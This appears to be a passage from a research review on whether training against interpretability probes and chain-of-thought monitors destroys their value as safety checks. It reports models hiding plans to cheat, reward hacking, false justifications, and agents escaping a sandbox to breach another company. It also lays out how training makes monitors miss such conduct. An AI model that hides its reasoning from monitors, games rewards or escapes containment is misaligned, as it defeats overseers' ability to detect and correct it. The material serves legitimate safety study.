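| Labelled direction removed, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction removed, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With the labelled direction removed from the gradient, most of the misalignment returned in the second epoch, as McGrath would predict. But GRASP also removes directions from the gradient, and it kept misalignment down for three epochs while the model learned its task almost fully. So the failure may depend on which directions a developer removes. Nadaf's results support this. Removing his persona directions from the weight updates had no effect (26.6 per cent misaligned, against 26.7 without the removal), and he found that these directions barely overlap with the ones through which training introduces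 the misalignment. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues acknowledge that GRASP works only if the unwanted trait is consistent across the examples and dominates the update, conditions that emergent misalignment is more likely to meet than a subtle fault.

Penalising features in the loss can fail in the same way as removing a direction. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) penalised a small set of features whenever fine-tuning moved them towards misalignment. This reduced misalignment by 93 per cent on average across six kinds of harmful training data. Misalignment returned after much longer training, and the paper's evidence suggests the model had come to rely on other features or layers.

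These experiments all used supervised learning. The closest test in reinforcement learning is *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which keeps trusted directions instead of removing suspect ones. The method trains for a few steps on clean examples, records the directions in which the parameters moved, and restricts later updates to those directions. This "substantially delays" reward hacking rather than preventing it.

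McGrath proposes instead letting gradient descent reach a low loss in a way that the developer can accept. He names CAFT, preventative steering and gradient routing among his inspirations. Preventative steering supplies the pirate-speak so that the parameters don't have to produce it, and gradient routing puts it where the developer can delete it. McGrath says Goodfire has found ways to modify the gradient that training has not bypassed "in our experiments so far", but the essay gives no details that others could check.

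### What the labels leave out

Critics of the essay object that choosing between labelled parts would avoid concealment only if developers could identify every part and interpret it correctly. Otherwise, selection would shift to parts that are unlabelled or mislabelled. This applies Yudkowsky's argument about incomplete detectors to incomplete dictionaries of features. McGrath himself acknowledges that sparse autoencoders miss much of the structure in a network's representations, and that the meaning of its components can drift during training.

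Nanda answers this kind of worry by arguing that an intervention doesn't have to be unbreakable, because gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a lower loss. If a model can fit its data only by getting around the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. But if the model can also fit the data in a way the developer wants, getting around the intervention only has to be harder than learning that alternative. He regards CAFT as evidence that this "seems to somewhat work".

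The reply is convincing for insecure code, because a model can learn to write it without becoming malicious in general. It is less convincing for the pirate texts, because no model can predict them well without producing pirate-speak. Removing the concept leaves no acceptable way to fit the data, so the developer has to supply the concept or store it somewhere. In reinforcement learning, honest work is usually an acceptable alternative, but on hard problems it often gets less reward than cheating, and an intervention has to overcome that whole difference. This may be why preventative steering reduced cheating in the number puzzles but did not eliminate it.

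Nanda's argument also works without complete labels, but it requires developers to know roughly how readily the model would learn the unwanted lesson compared with the alternative. At present they find out by training the model and testing it.

### Separating beliefs from desires

Byrnes's proposal does use a detector's score in the reward, but it limits what the reward can change. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, he offers a simplified model of the brain in which desires assign a value to whatever a person is thinking. If b is a list of numbers that represents a plan and its expected consequences, the value is roughly

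V = w · b

The system learns to form b by predicting what will happen and correcting b when the predictions are wrong. Reward changes only w, which determines the value the system assigns to each kind of plan. In Byrnes's words, "the loop doesn't close," so a detector that reads b can lower the value of deceptive plans without directly changing how b represents deception.

In a footnote of 13 February 2026, he concedes that the reward can still reinforce a deceptive plan that the system tries by chance and the detector misses. The system might also start with a plan that only partly escapes detection, earn some reward for it, and improve on it step by step. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector exerted the same indirect pressure.

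He doesn't think the arrangement is very robust even in people. Someone who finds the reaction to eye contact unpleasant may learn to avoid eye contact and other situations that trigger such reactions, while still understanding what other people feel. Their beliefs remain accurate but no longer produce the reward that was supposed to follow from them.

Ordinary language models lack this separation, since a reward can change any of their parameters. RLFR's frozen copy is only a partial substitute, because its activations show how the original model processes the text, which the trained model may represent differently.

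A commenter under Byrnes's post suggests using gradient routing to create the separation, so that rewards from a detector update only the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter doesn't know whether such parameters exist in a language model, whether developers could create them without making the model less capable, or whether training would still weaken the detector indirectly.

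## If interpretability is used in training, can anything still check the model?

Whichever of these methods a developer uses, someone has to decide whether the finished model is safe to release. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed using interpretability to check the model independently at this stage. The strongest argument for the prohibition starts from his proposal.

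### Interpretability as a test set

Machine learning researchers usually keep some data, called the test set, out of training. A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers need the test set to measure how well it handles new ones. Amodei applies this idea to alignment, with human feedback and similar methods as the training set and interpretability as the test set. He hopes interpretability will one day work like a brain scan, revealing a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power. He compares relying on behavioural tests to asking people whether they are terrorists.

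In a footnote, Amodei writes that developers should be "very hesitant" to train production models on interpretability outputs, because doing so destroys the independence of the signal. He adds that they should avoid consulting the test too often during one production run, since every change they make in response passes a little information about the test into training. He expects this leak to be much slower than the one from training on the outputs directly. A rough count supports him, since a pass-or-fail verdict on a finished model contains at most one bit of information, whereas Goodfire's probes scored nearly 12 million responses in a single RLFR run.

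This is milder than Zvi's rule, since it stops short of a ban and lets researchers experiment on models that nobody will release. But it gives a reason why a ban might be worth its drawbacks. Developers have many ways to make a model behave well, but very few ways to find out whether a well-behaved model has hidden aims. If a tool can do only one of these jobs, they should save it for finding hidden aims, where they have fewer alternatives.

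### Why rejecting a model differs from training it to pass

Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) that discarding models that fail a check is not just a weaker form of training against it, although both select for models that pass. Suppose Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and both test people by having them translate one sentence. Alice stops passers-by and asks them without warning, so the first to succeed probably does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first person to read it looks up the translation.

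In MacDermott's main example, 90 per cent of a developer's training ideas produce a misaligned model. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones, so out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass. If the developer tries ideas at random until a model passes, that model has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned.

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, and every misaligned model that fails could pass after a small change to its parameters. MacDermott thinks training would probably just make that change, leaving the chance of alignment at 10 per cent. He says this figure is an intuition, because nobody can be sure what path training will take, whereas the 50 per cent follows mathematically from his assumptions.

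How much rejection helps depends on how common misaligned candidates are. Take a detector that misses 10 per cent of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of aligned ones. The share of misaligned models among those that pass is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

where p is the share of candidates that are misaligned, m is the miss rate and f is the false alarm rate. If half of 1,000 candidates are misaligned, 50 misaligned and 475 aligned models pass, so about 9.5 per cent of those that pass are misaligned. The table also shows the result if the miss rate rises while the false alarm rate stays the same:

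| Misaligned candidates | Misaligned among those that pass, 10% missed | 60% missed | 95% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5% | 39% | 50% |
| 90% | 49% | 85% | 90% |
| 99% | 91% | 98% | 99% |

In the bottom row, a developer would have to train about nine models to get one that passes, and that model would probably still be misaligned. MacDermott accepts that validation does little good when aligned models are this rare or detectors are poor. He is arguing against the view that a developer who detects misalignment can only stop developing AI or train against the detector.

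The 10 per cent miss rate applies to models that were not trained against the detector. Once training rewards low detector scores, the misaligned models that remain are increasingly ones the detector misses, so the miss rate rises. If it reaches 95 per cent, misaligned models pass as often as aligned ones, and a pass provides no information.

MacDermott's example leaves out that training can also reduce the share of candidates that are misaligned. Suppose training halves that share, from 50 to 25 per cent, but makes the detector useless. Then 25 per cent of the models that pass are misaligned, compared with 9.5 per cent if the developer had only rejected the models that failed. Training would have to cut the misaligned share by about four fifths to do as well as rejection. But if 99 per cent of candidates are misaligned, rejection still leaves 91 per cent of the passing models misaligned,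 so training only has to bring the share below 91 per cent to do better. The argument for rejection is therefore weakest in the situation that pessimists such as Yudkowsky expect, although they don't expect training to do much good there either.

After a model is trained against a monitor, a low score from that monitor may not mean that the model behaves well. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems, each with one visible test that the model could pass without solving the problem. In each of six runs, they penalised the model using one of two monitors that estimate how early in its reasoning it settles on an answer. Before training, both monitors distinguished cheating from honest answers moderately well. After training, the median score was zero in every run. Yet hidden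 tests, which played no part in training, showed that the model cheated in 9 to 16 per cent of answers in three runs and in 88 to 94 per cent in the other three. Among the runs that used one of the monitors, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average score.

In three further runs, Zhou and Tao used a probe that had also passed their preliminary check. During training they applied it at a different point in the text from where they had checked it, and its score was close to zero from the first step. The model cheated in about 96 per cent of answers. A developer watching only the score could have concluded that training had prevented cheating, when the probe was failing to detect it.

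Real developers choose each training idea based on how the last one did, rather than at random. MacDermott acknowledges that this can overfit to the check, but says that in practice it is much less of a problem than training on the check. A commenter under his post adds that the ideas may not be independent, so if alignment turns out to be hard, nearly all of them may fail and trying more will not help.

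*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects that ordinary training objectives already include many imperfect measures of alignment. Developers can't avoid training on some of these measures, so they have to choose which to train on and which to hold back, and that choice determines how well they can measure alignment afterwards.

### Cheap tools for training, expensive tools for testing

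McGrath accepts that using interpretability in training could compromise it as a test. In Goodfire's essay on intentional design, he proposes using different techniques for training and testing. Training tools run constantly, so they must use little compute, and he would use sparse autoencoders and similar methods there. A developer needs to examine a finished model thoroughly only once, so that examination can use much more compute. McGrath would reserve other tools for it, such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that carry out long interpretability investigations. He is optimistic mostly because of how capable he expects those agents to become.

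McGrath also warns that all these tools may have to rely on some shared principle, such as superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. If a model came to represent something in a way that violated a shared assumption, several tools could miss it at once. He has more confidence in activation oracles because they can express more complicated relationships than a sparse autoencoder can. Prasad and colleagues, by contrast, kept their reward probes small. Developers could do both by using small probes in training and reserving activation oracles for checking the model, but McGrath calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before use on a leading company's model. Nanda, writing in the same month, said he did not know whether training against a probe would break activation oracles.

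A test that takes a lot of resources to run may still miss the same misaligned models as the detector used in training. Suppose a developer trains against detector A and tests with detector B, which misses 10 per cent of misaligned models. After training, the misaligned models that remain are mostly ones that A misses, so B's usefulness depends on how many of those it also misses. If A and B make mistakes independently, B still misses 10 per cent of the remaining misaligned models. If half of the candidates are misaligned, 9.5 per cent of those that pass B would be misaligned, as before.

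But suppose that A originally missed 10 per cent of misaligned models, and that B misses 60 per cent of those and 4.4 per cent of the rest. B's overall miss rate is again

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 4.4% = 10%

so an ordinary evaluation of B would reveal no problem. After training against A, B's miss rate would approach 60 per cent, and 39 per cent of the models that pass would be misaligned. Nothing about B has changed in this example. The developer has merely trained away the cases that B was good at detecting.

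The same condition applies to using several detectors at the end of training. MacDermott suggests that a few decent, independent detectors could be as good as one very good one. If 99 per cent of candidates are misaligned and each detector has the original error rates, 91 per cent of the models that pass one detector are misaligned. That share falls to 52 per cent among models that pass two independent detectors, and to about 10 per cent among those that pass three. If all three detectors make the same mistakes, it stays at 91 per cent.

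### Do detectors fail together?

Detectors may fail together because they have the same blind spots from the start or because training against one damages another. Wong and colleagues observed such damage, but only among language-model judges that all did the same kind of work.

*Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a 2026 study from Aether Research, found that training against a language-model monitor can degrade a deception probe, and that training against the probe can degrade the monitor. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe will still work after training against a text monitor just because the probe reads activations and the monitor reads text. But the damage doesn't always occur. In RLFR, for example, the monitoring probes still worked well after training against the reward probes.

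A probe can also fail when nobody has trained against a detector. In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe in the reward, on programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Before training, general deception probes distinguished a deceptive answer from an honest one in about 99 per cent of pairs. After training, they did so in 38 to 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The prohibition would not have prevented this, because the training already complied with it.

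Refitting the general probes after training did not solve the problem, but a new probe trained on examples from the programming task identified the cheating perfectly. The information was still in the activations, but finding it required labelled examples of this particular fault. Developers can collect such examples only for faults they already know about.

### Fitting new probes after training

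Nanda expected a new probe to work if the developer had trained against a frozen one. He was more worried about refitting the probe during training, for example every 100 steps, because that might produce a model whose activations no probe could easily read. He also thought refitting would probably make the training more effective, so developers would have a reason to do it.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tested both expectations. They trained Qwen3-14B to be more honest, and trained Mistral 7B and a Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, both of which comply with harmful requests, to be less harmful. They differentiated through the probes instead of using them as a reward, and either left the probes unchanged or updated them after every training step.

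Nanda was right about effectiveness. With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero but the models remained harmful. Updated probes reduced harmfulness substantially, although part of the reduction came from garbled answers, especially with Mistral. On MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, Qwen's honesty score rose from 47 per cent to between 63 and 75 per cent, depending on the probe type, and its answers remained coherent.

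His worry about readability received much less support. The researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models and measured how often they ranked a harmful or dishonest example above a harmless or honest one:

| Model examined | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88% | 89% | 99% |
| After training against one linear probe | 87% | 90% | 98% |
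| After training against 16 non-linear probes | 85% | 87% | 99% |

In another set of harmfulness runs, the researchers fitted new probes from scratch after each step, which is closer to what Nanda had in mind. New probes still ranked 84 to 90 per cent of pairs correctly after training, but some later layers had become harder to read. The percentages don't reflect this because they come from each model's best layer.

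*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* rightly presents these results as evidence against a categorical ban. Training directly against probes changed the model's behaviour, and new probes could still detect the concept in its activations, even when the probes used in training kept adapting. But training lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, with 16 prompts per step. The main test also used labelled answers from existing datasets, so it shows that the trained model's activations still distinguish harmful text from harmless text, but not that a probe would catch a fault in what the model itself writes. And the new probes were built from the same kind of labelled examples as the ones used in training, so any mistake in those examples would affect both.

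### Kokotajlo's version of the rule

In a LessWrong comment, Kokotajlo gave a version of the rule that allows some training on a model's internals. He sees no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on chains of thought, because good behaviour in training is itself only a proxy for good behaviour when the stakes are high. He thinks it is very important that developers keep "SOME held-out test set" that reveals what the model is really thinking, and that they not train on it or on "anything remotely similar to it". Ideally they would keep several, and he considers the chain of thought the best candidate.

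Zvi's rule forbids training on any interpretability technique, but Kokotajlo's allows training on some, as long as developers hold back at least one that works differently. Simply reserving a particular probe isn't enough, because a second linear probe for deception, fitted to similar examples, would be a poor test of a model trained against the first. McGrath's activation oracles might qualify, depending on how much they have in common with the tools used in training.

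It is hard to decide which tools count as similar. Aether's results suggest that developers can't tell just from what each tool reads. They would have to train a model against one tool, then check the other tool's results from before and after training against an independent measure of the fault. Hidden tests provide such a measure for cheating on programming problems. For a concealed aim, researchers would have to plant the fault themselves, and the result might not apply to a fault that arises naturally.

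Under Kokotajlo's version, developers reserve their best measure of a model's thinking for testing and have to train on worse ones, so the model may be less aligned than it could have been. If it fails the test, they can discard it or look for the cause, but each repair they choose because it improves the test result makes the test a little less independent, as Amodei warned.

### Is there a dependable check to protect?

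In February 2026, Nanda wrote that it was not yet settled whether interpretability is useful as a test. Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the reports that developers publish on how they tested a new model. Nanda considered these uses experimental and did not think that any release decision depended on them. If he is right, a developer who trains on interpretability signals today would give up a check that is barely in use yet.

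Amodei described his proposal as an aspiration. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he bet that it would become a dependable diagnostic tool within five to ten years. As early evidence, he described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some of them with help from interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help investigators who know there is a fault to find, but certifying that a model has no serious fault is much harder.

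The probe experiments published since February mostly support Nanda. Even before any training against probes, the best honesty probe for Qwen3-14B ranked lies and honest answers correctly in 99 per cent of pairs on the kind of lies it had learned from, but in only 73 per cent on MASK. A detector that weak would probably miss most lies if it were set to flag only 5 per cent of honest answers. The 10 per cent miss rate in the calculation above is therefore optimistic for deception in unfamiliar situations.

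This makes the immediate loss from training on probes smaller than Amodei's argument suggests, but a developer may also want to examine the model later with newer tools. Whether those tools would work on a model trained against the current probes again depends on whether they share the probes' failures, which nobody can measure for tools that don't exist yet. The harm would be largely confined to models trained this way. If a developer builds a later model without using those models or training against probes, the earlier training should not affect how well the new tools work on it.

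## What do AI developers do in practice?

OpenAI has adopted a version of the prohibition for chains of thought. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) describes the company's ongoing commitment not to apply optimisation pressure to them directly. OpenAI has a practical reason for this commitment, since it uses monitors that read its models' reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk.

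### Stated policies

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of its guidelines is that automated graders, which are language models whose scores feed into the reward, should not be able to see a model's reasoning. A grader that can read the reasoning may reward or punish it even if nobody intended that.

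Under the guidelines, developers should also adjust their graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. Misconduct should therefore count against a model when it is visible in the model's actions, but not when it can be detected only from the reasoning. This is close to Zvi's rule, but it applies to only one kind of detector.

Another guideline is for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds for holding models back. This could put some pressure on the chain of thought. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted, in one study, how often its models wrote that they suspected a test. A developer that holds back models for writing such things selects for models that don't write them, though this pressure is much weaker than that from a reward.

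Anthropic's position is less clear. Amodei has urged hesitation about training production models on interpretability outputs, but the company seems to have been undecided for a time about chains of thought. In October 2026 its alignment blog published *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, by Hu, Ward and colleagues, most of them from outside Anthropic. It warns that including a monitor's verdicts in the reward can reinforce misconduct the monitor misses. Google DeepMind researchers helped write the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which describes chains of thought as valuable partly because the reward normally acts on them only indirectly. Both are research publications and don't commit either company to a policy.

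OpenAI also reads activations, and the published accounts describe this as monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* lists three checks in sequence: probes look for suspicious patterns in the activations, reviewer models examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene. OpenAI applies the system to all its frontier reinforcement learning runs. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they halt the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

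When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is for all the system's layers together, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

A probe used as an alarm puts no direct pressure on the model. If staff respond by repairing the environment and restarting the run, they exert only the kind of indirect pressure that worried Baker and colleagues. Using the probe's score as a reward would be a much larger step. The published experiments with probe rewards, including RLFR, used fairly small open models, so they don't show what large developers do with their own models.

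### Anthropic's accidents

A developer that intends to keep the chain of thought out of the reward can still fail to do so. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three cases in which Anthropic exposed its models' chains of thought to the training signal.

In the largest such case, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that a technical error had exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought to the reward function in about 8 per cent of training episodes. The error had already affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and had gone unnoticed for a long time. According to a passage quoted by a commenter under Redwood's post, it was limited to three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics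 tasks.

Anthropic had already found a separate error in the training of Opus 4.6. That error exposed less than 0.01 per cent of samples, but they were concentrated near the end of training, where Redwood Research thinks they could still have influenced behaviour. The third case, Opus 4, was apparently a misunderstanding, because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid training on chains of thought.

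Redwood Research admits that it is speculating about how the errors arose. It suspects that many teams were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It thinks that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the large error, and simple arithmetic supports this. If 8 per cent of inputs contain a chain of thought, the chance that 100 random ones include none is

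0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 4,000. For the smaller error, the same inspection would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of success. A better test for rare errors is to take many episodes, change only the chain of thought in each, and see whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

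It is uncertain how much damage the errors did. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, and that training is largely responsible, but he doesn't think the errors are the main cause. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's risk report relies little on the chain of thought. Redwood is more concerned that a company that can't keep one signal out of training may let in others, including the tests it uses to decide whether a model is safe.

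In the same post, Redwood congratulated OpenAI for seemingly keeping such pressure off its own models' chains of thought. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same mistake.

### OpenAI's accident

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought. When the company used it to scan earlier training runs, it found graders that had access to the reasoning of the models they scored. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of trajectories, which are complete records of attempts at a task. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood before publication, which led to the assessment *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

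OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability, which it defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is deceiving someone. It first compared graders that could read the chain of thought with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measurable difference in the rewards. It then checked a monitorability score it had introduced in 2025, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found the score unchanged. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

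Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80 per cent of the concern the accident would otherwise have added to his view of deploying these models. He considered this moderately strong evidence that the accident had done no harm, because a large effect would have shown up in at least one of the two tests.

A small effect might not have. OpenAI's graders disagreed about as often when one could read the reasoning as when neither could and their prompts differed slightly. If two such prompts produce different verdicts 3 per cent of the time, nobody would notice a 1 per cent effect from reading the chain of thought. And 1 per cent could matter in a very large training run. The reviewer supposes, for illustration, that the run contained ten trillion tokens:

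1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens

This is an upper estimate of the amount of text for which the reasoning could have changed the reward. OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons. The reviewer thinks that even this small fraction of OpenAI's training might exceed the amount used in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability deteriorates.

He also describes a kind of damage that the monitorability score could miss. If the model mentioned wanting power in 0.1 per cent of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered the reward for this, the model might learn to stop mentioning it without otherwise changing its reasoning. Such mentions would appear in 15 of every million trajectories (the review gives 150, apparently by mistake). OpenAI staff told him they thought this scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. He thought there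 was perhaps a 3 per cent chance that the accident had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or other concerning things.

Monitors would probably still work in that case, since a model that tried to do something harmful would have to reason about it. But developers would lose an early sign that the model has bad aims. Later models might also inherit the problem if OpenAI trained them on this model's outputs.

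OpenAI also ran experiments to find out how much training on chains of thought it takes to change them. In all but one, it applied this training to more samples than it had for any affected model it had released, and the properties it measured did not change substantially. Redwood Research finds this evidence compelling for those properties, which include how confident the reasoning sounds. But rare admissions of bad aims may disappear at a different rate, and Redwood's reviewer would like OpenAI to test for that.

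He thinks the evidence looks very reasonable to someone who trusts that the missing details are favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" to someone who assumes that OpenAI selected what to publish. OpenAI has since given outsiders more access through agreements it signed with four organisations in November 2026, which Zvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six from Apollo Research is to spend four months inside the company examining, among other things, whether training rewarded subversion and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can see training data and records of interventions during training. OpenAI may ask it to withhold confidential evidence, but may not ask it to withhold a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

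### How training on answers changes the reasoning

Even if no grader ever sees the chain of thought, training on answers can still change it. Call the prompt x, the chain of thought c and the answer y. The model writes c first and then writes y with c in view, so the probability of the whole response is π(c|x) × π(y|x,c). When the reward R depends only on the answer, the policy gradient is

E[(R(y) − b)(∇log π(c|x) + ∇log π(y|x,c))]

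where b is the baseline, as before. The first of the two gradients makes chains of thought more probable if they tend to lead to well-rewarded answers. The grader doesn't need to read them for this to happen.

Suppose that a coding model openly plans to cheat in half of its attempts, and cheats in all of them. In the other half, its reasoning doesn't mention cheating, but it still cheats half of the time. A grader that sees only the code catches 70 per cent of the cheating that follows an open plan, which tends to be crude, and 40 per cent of the rest. The model gets a reward of 1 for undetected cheating, 0 for detected cheating, and 0.6 on average for honest work.

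| Reasoning | Share of attempts | Attempts that cheat | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans openly to cheat | 50% | 100% | 0.3 |
| Doesn't mention cheating | 50% | 50% | 0.6 |

Training favours reasoning that does not openly state a plan to cheat. Once this has replaced reasoning that does, the model cheats in 50 per cent of attempts, down from 75 per cent. But a monitor that relies on openly stated plans would go from catching two thirds of the cheating to catching none of it. The result resembles OpenAI's 2025 experiment, although in this case nobody trained on the chain of thought.

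Habits can also carry over from answers to reasoning, since the same parameters produce both. A model that has learned to sound harmless in its answers may come to sound harmless in its reasoning. Greenblatt thinks something like this explains much of the difference he sees in Anthropic's models, which he thinks don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their answers.

Each route has a possible remedy. A developer can apply a penalty for bad answers only to the answer's tokens, which removes the first gradient for that penalty, so the model learns to write a different answer after the same reasoning. A developer can also have separate models write the reasoning and the answer to keep habits from carrying over. Neither remedy is complete, because the reasoning model still has to learn from the task reward to get better at the task. A second model also adds to the cost.

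Redwood Research says that researchers have observed such spillover in practice, and that it plausibly affects monitorability more than OpenAI's accident. In a related 2025 study reported by Exame, Anthropic researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to, and the models often made up false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hint.

A KL penalty, the usual precaution against reward hacking, may make the hacking that remains harder to detect in a model's reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so anyway during reinforcement learning. The model's reasoning matched its actions in a run without a KL penalty but not in a run with one. The comparison rests on two runs, so it may not hold up.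 One possible explanation is that the penalty discourages text the starting model would rarely write, such as a plan to cheat. If the model can cheat without writing out the plan, writing it adds a penalty and no reward.

A developer that obeys the prohibition can therefore still end up with a chain of thought that its monitors can't use. OpenAI also expects monitoring to become harder for other reasons. In 2025 it reported that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. By November 2026, its researchers had studied two indirect measures. One is how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning, which improves with better initial training and some changes to their architecture. The other is how well models can control what they write in their reasoning, which can increase with reinforcement learning and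 with training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes from them that its models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In OpenAI's standard tests, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning already contained less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

### Should chains of thought have stricter protection than activations?

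Some people who accept training on activations would still forbid training on chains of thought. They argue that developers have more ways to replace a damaged probe than a damaged text monitor. A developer can reserve probes fitted to other layers or data, and fit new ones after training. But if training moves some of the reasoning out of the text, no monitor that reads only the text can recover it, so text monitors are more likely than probes to fail together.

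They also point out that people can read a chain of thought but not activations, so a penalty based on a probe doesn't take away anything that human auditors were using. The penalty can change what the model writes, but in their view, the evasions researchers have seen so far are fairly easy to spot by reading the chain of thought.

The first argument is stronger, and the experiments with newly fitted probes support it. But those probes needed labelled examples of the fault, which a person reading a chain of thought does not need. The two kinds of detector are also not fully separate, because Aether Research found that training against a probe can degrade a text monitor.

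The second argument is getting weaker as practice changes. OpenAI now uses probes to screen its frontier training runs first, so if the probes became less reliable, later layers of monitoring could have less to examine. If chains of thought become harder to use, as OpenAI expects, developers will rely more on activations, and training on activations now could weaken that fallback. This reasoning supports a policy of protecting whatever a developer's monitoring depends on, which may differ between companies and change over time.

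A readable chain of thought can also mislead a monitor. In a simulated safety test by AISI, which Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference. AISI warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the chain of thought made GPT-4o a much better monitor, so its value evidently depends on the monitor and the model being watched.

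Redwood Research thinks activists and company staff would be mistaken to focus too much on preventing training on chains of thought, because other threats might make chains of thought unusable for monitoring even if that effort succeeded. This isn't an argument for allowing such training, and Redwood criticized Anthropic for failing to prevent it.

A more direct challenge comes from training that tries to make chains of thought more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a further stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for what it reveals about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which for a given prompt is

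I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output, and H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought. If two outputs are equally likely beforehand and the reasoning makes clear which one will follow, it has supplied one bit of information.

The method needs no labels and no monitor, so the model has no detector to evade. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose chains of thought researchers had deliberately made less useful, in one case by training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. On models that had not been altered this way, the method helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe responses.

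Zvi's rule would forbid this because the reward acts directly on the reasoning. OpenAI's commitment would too, if the company applied it literally. The result suggests that such a ban could rule out a way to repair the damage it is meant to prevent. But mutual information rewards reasoning that predicts the output, even if it doesn't explain it. A chain of thought containing a complete draft of a program would predict the final program almost perfectly, but could still leave out that the model was deliberately cheating.

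## Why is there no agreement on a prohibition?

Zvi's rule would forbid Bakker and Anwar's method even though the method made chains of thought easier to monitor, so the rule's supporters have to decide whether to follow its wording or its purpose. People who argue about "training on interpretability" also often have different practices in mind. Others mean the same practice but expect different results from it, or disagree about whether to trust the companies involved.

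### What would a rule cover?

A detector can influence training in at least six ways, listed here from the most direct to the least:

| Use | What the detector's verdict does | What happens to a fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
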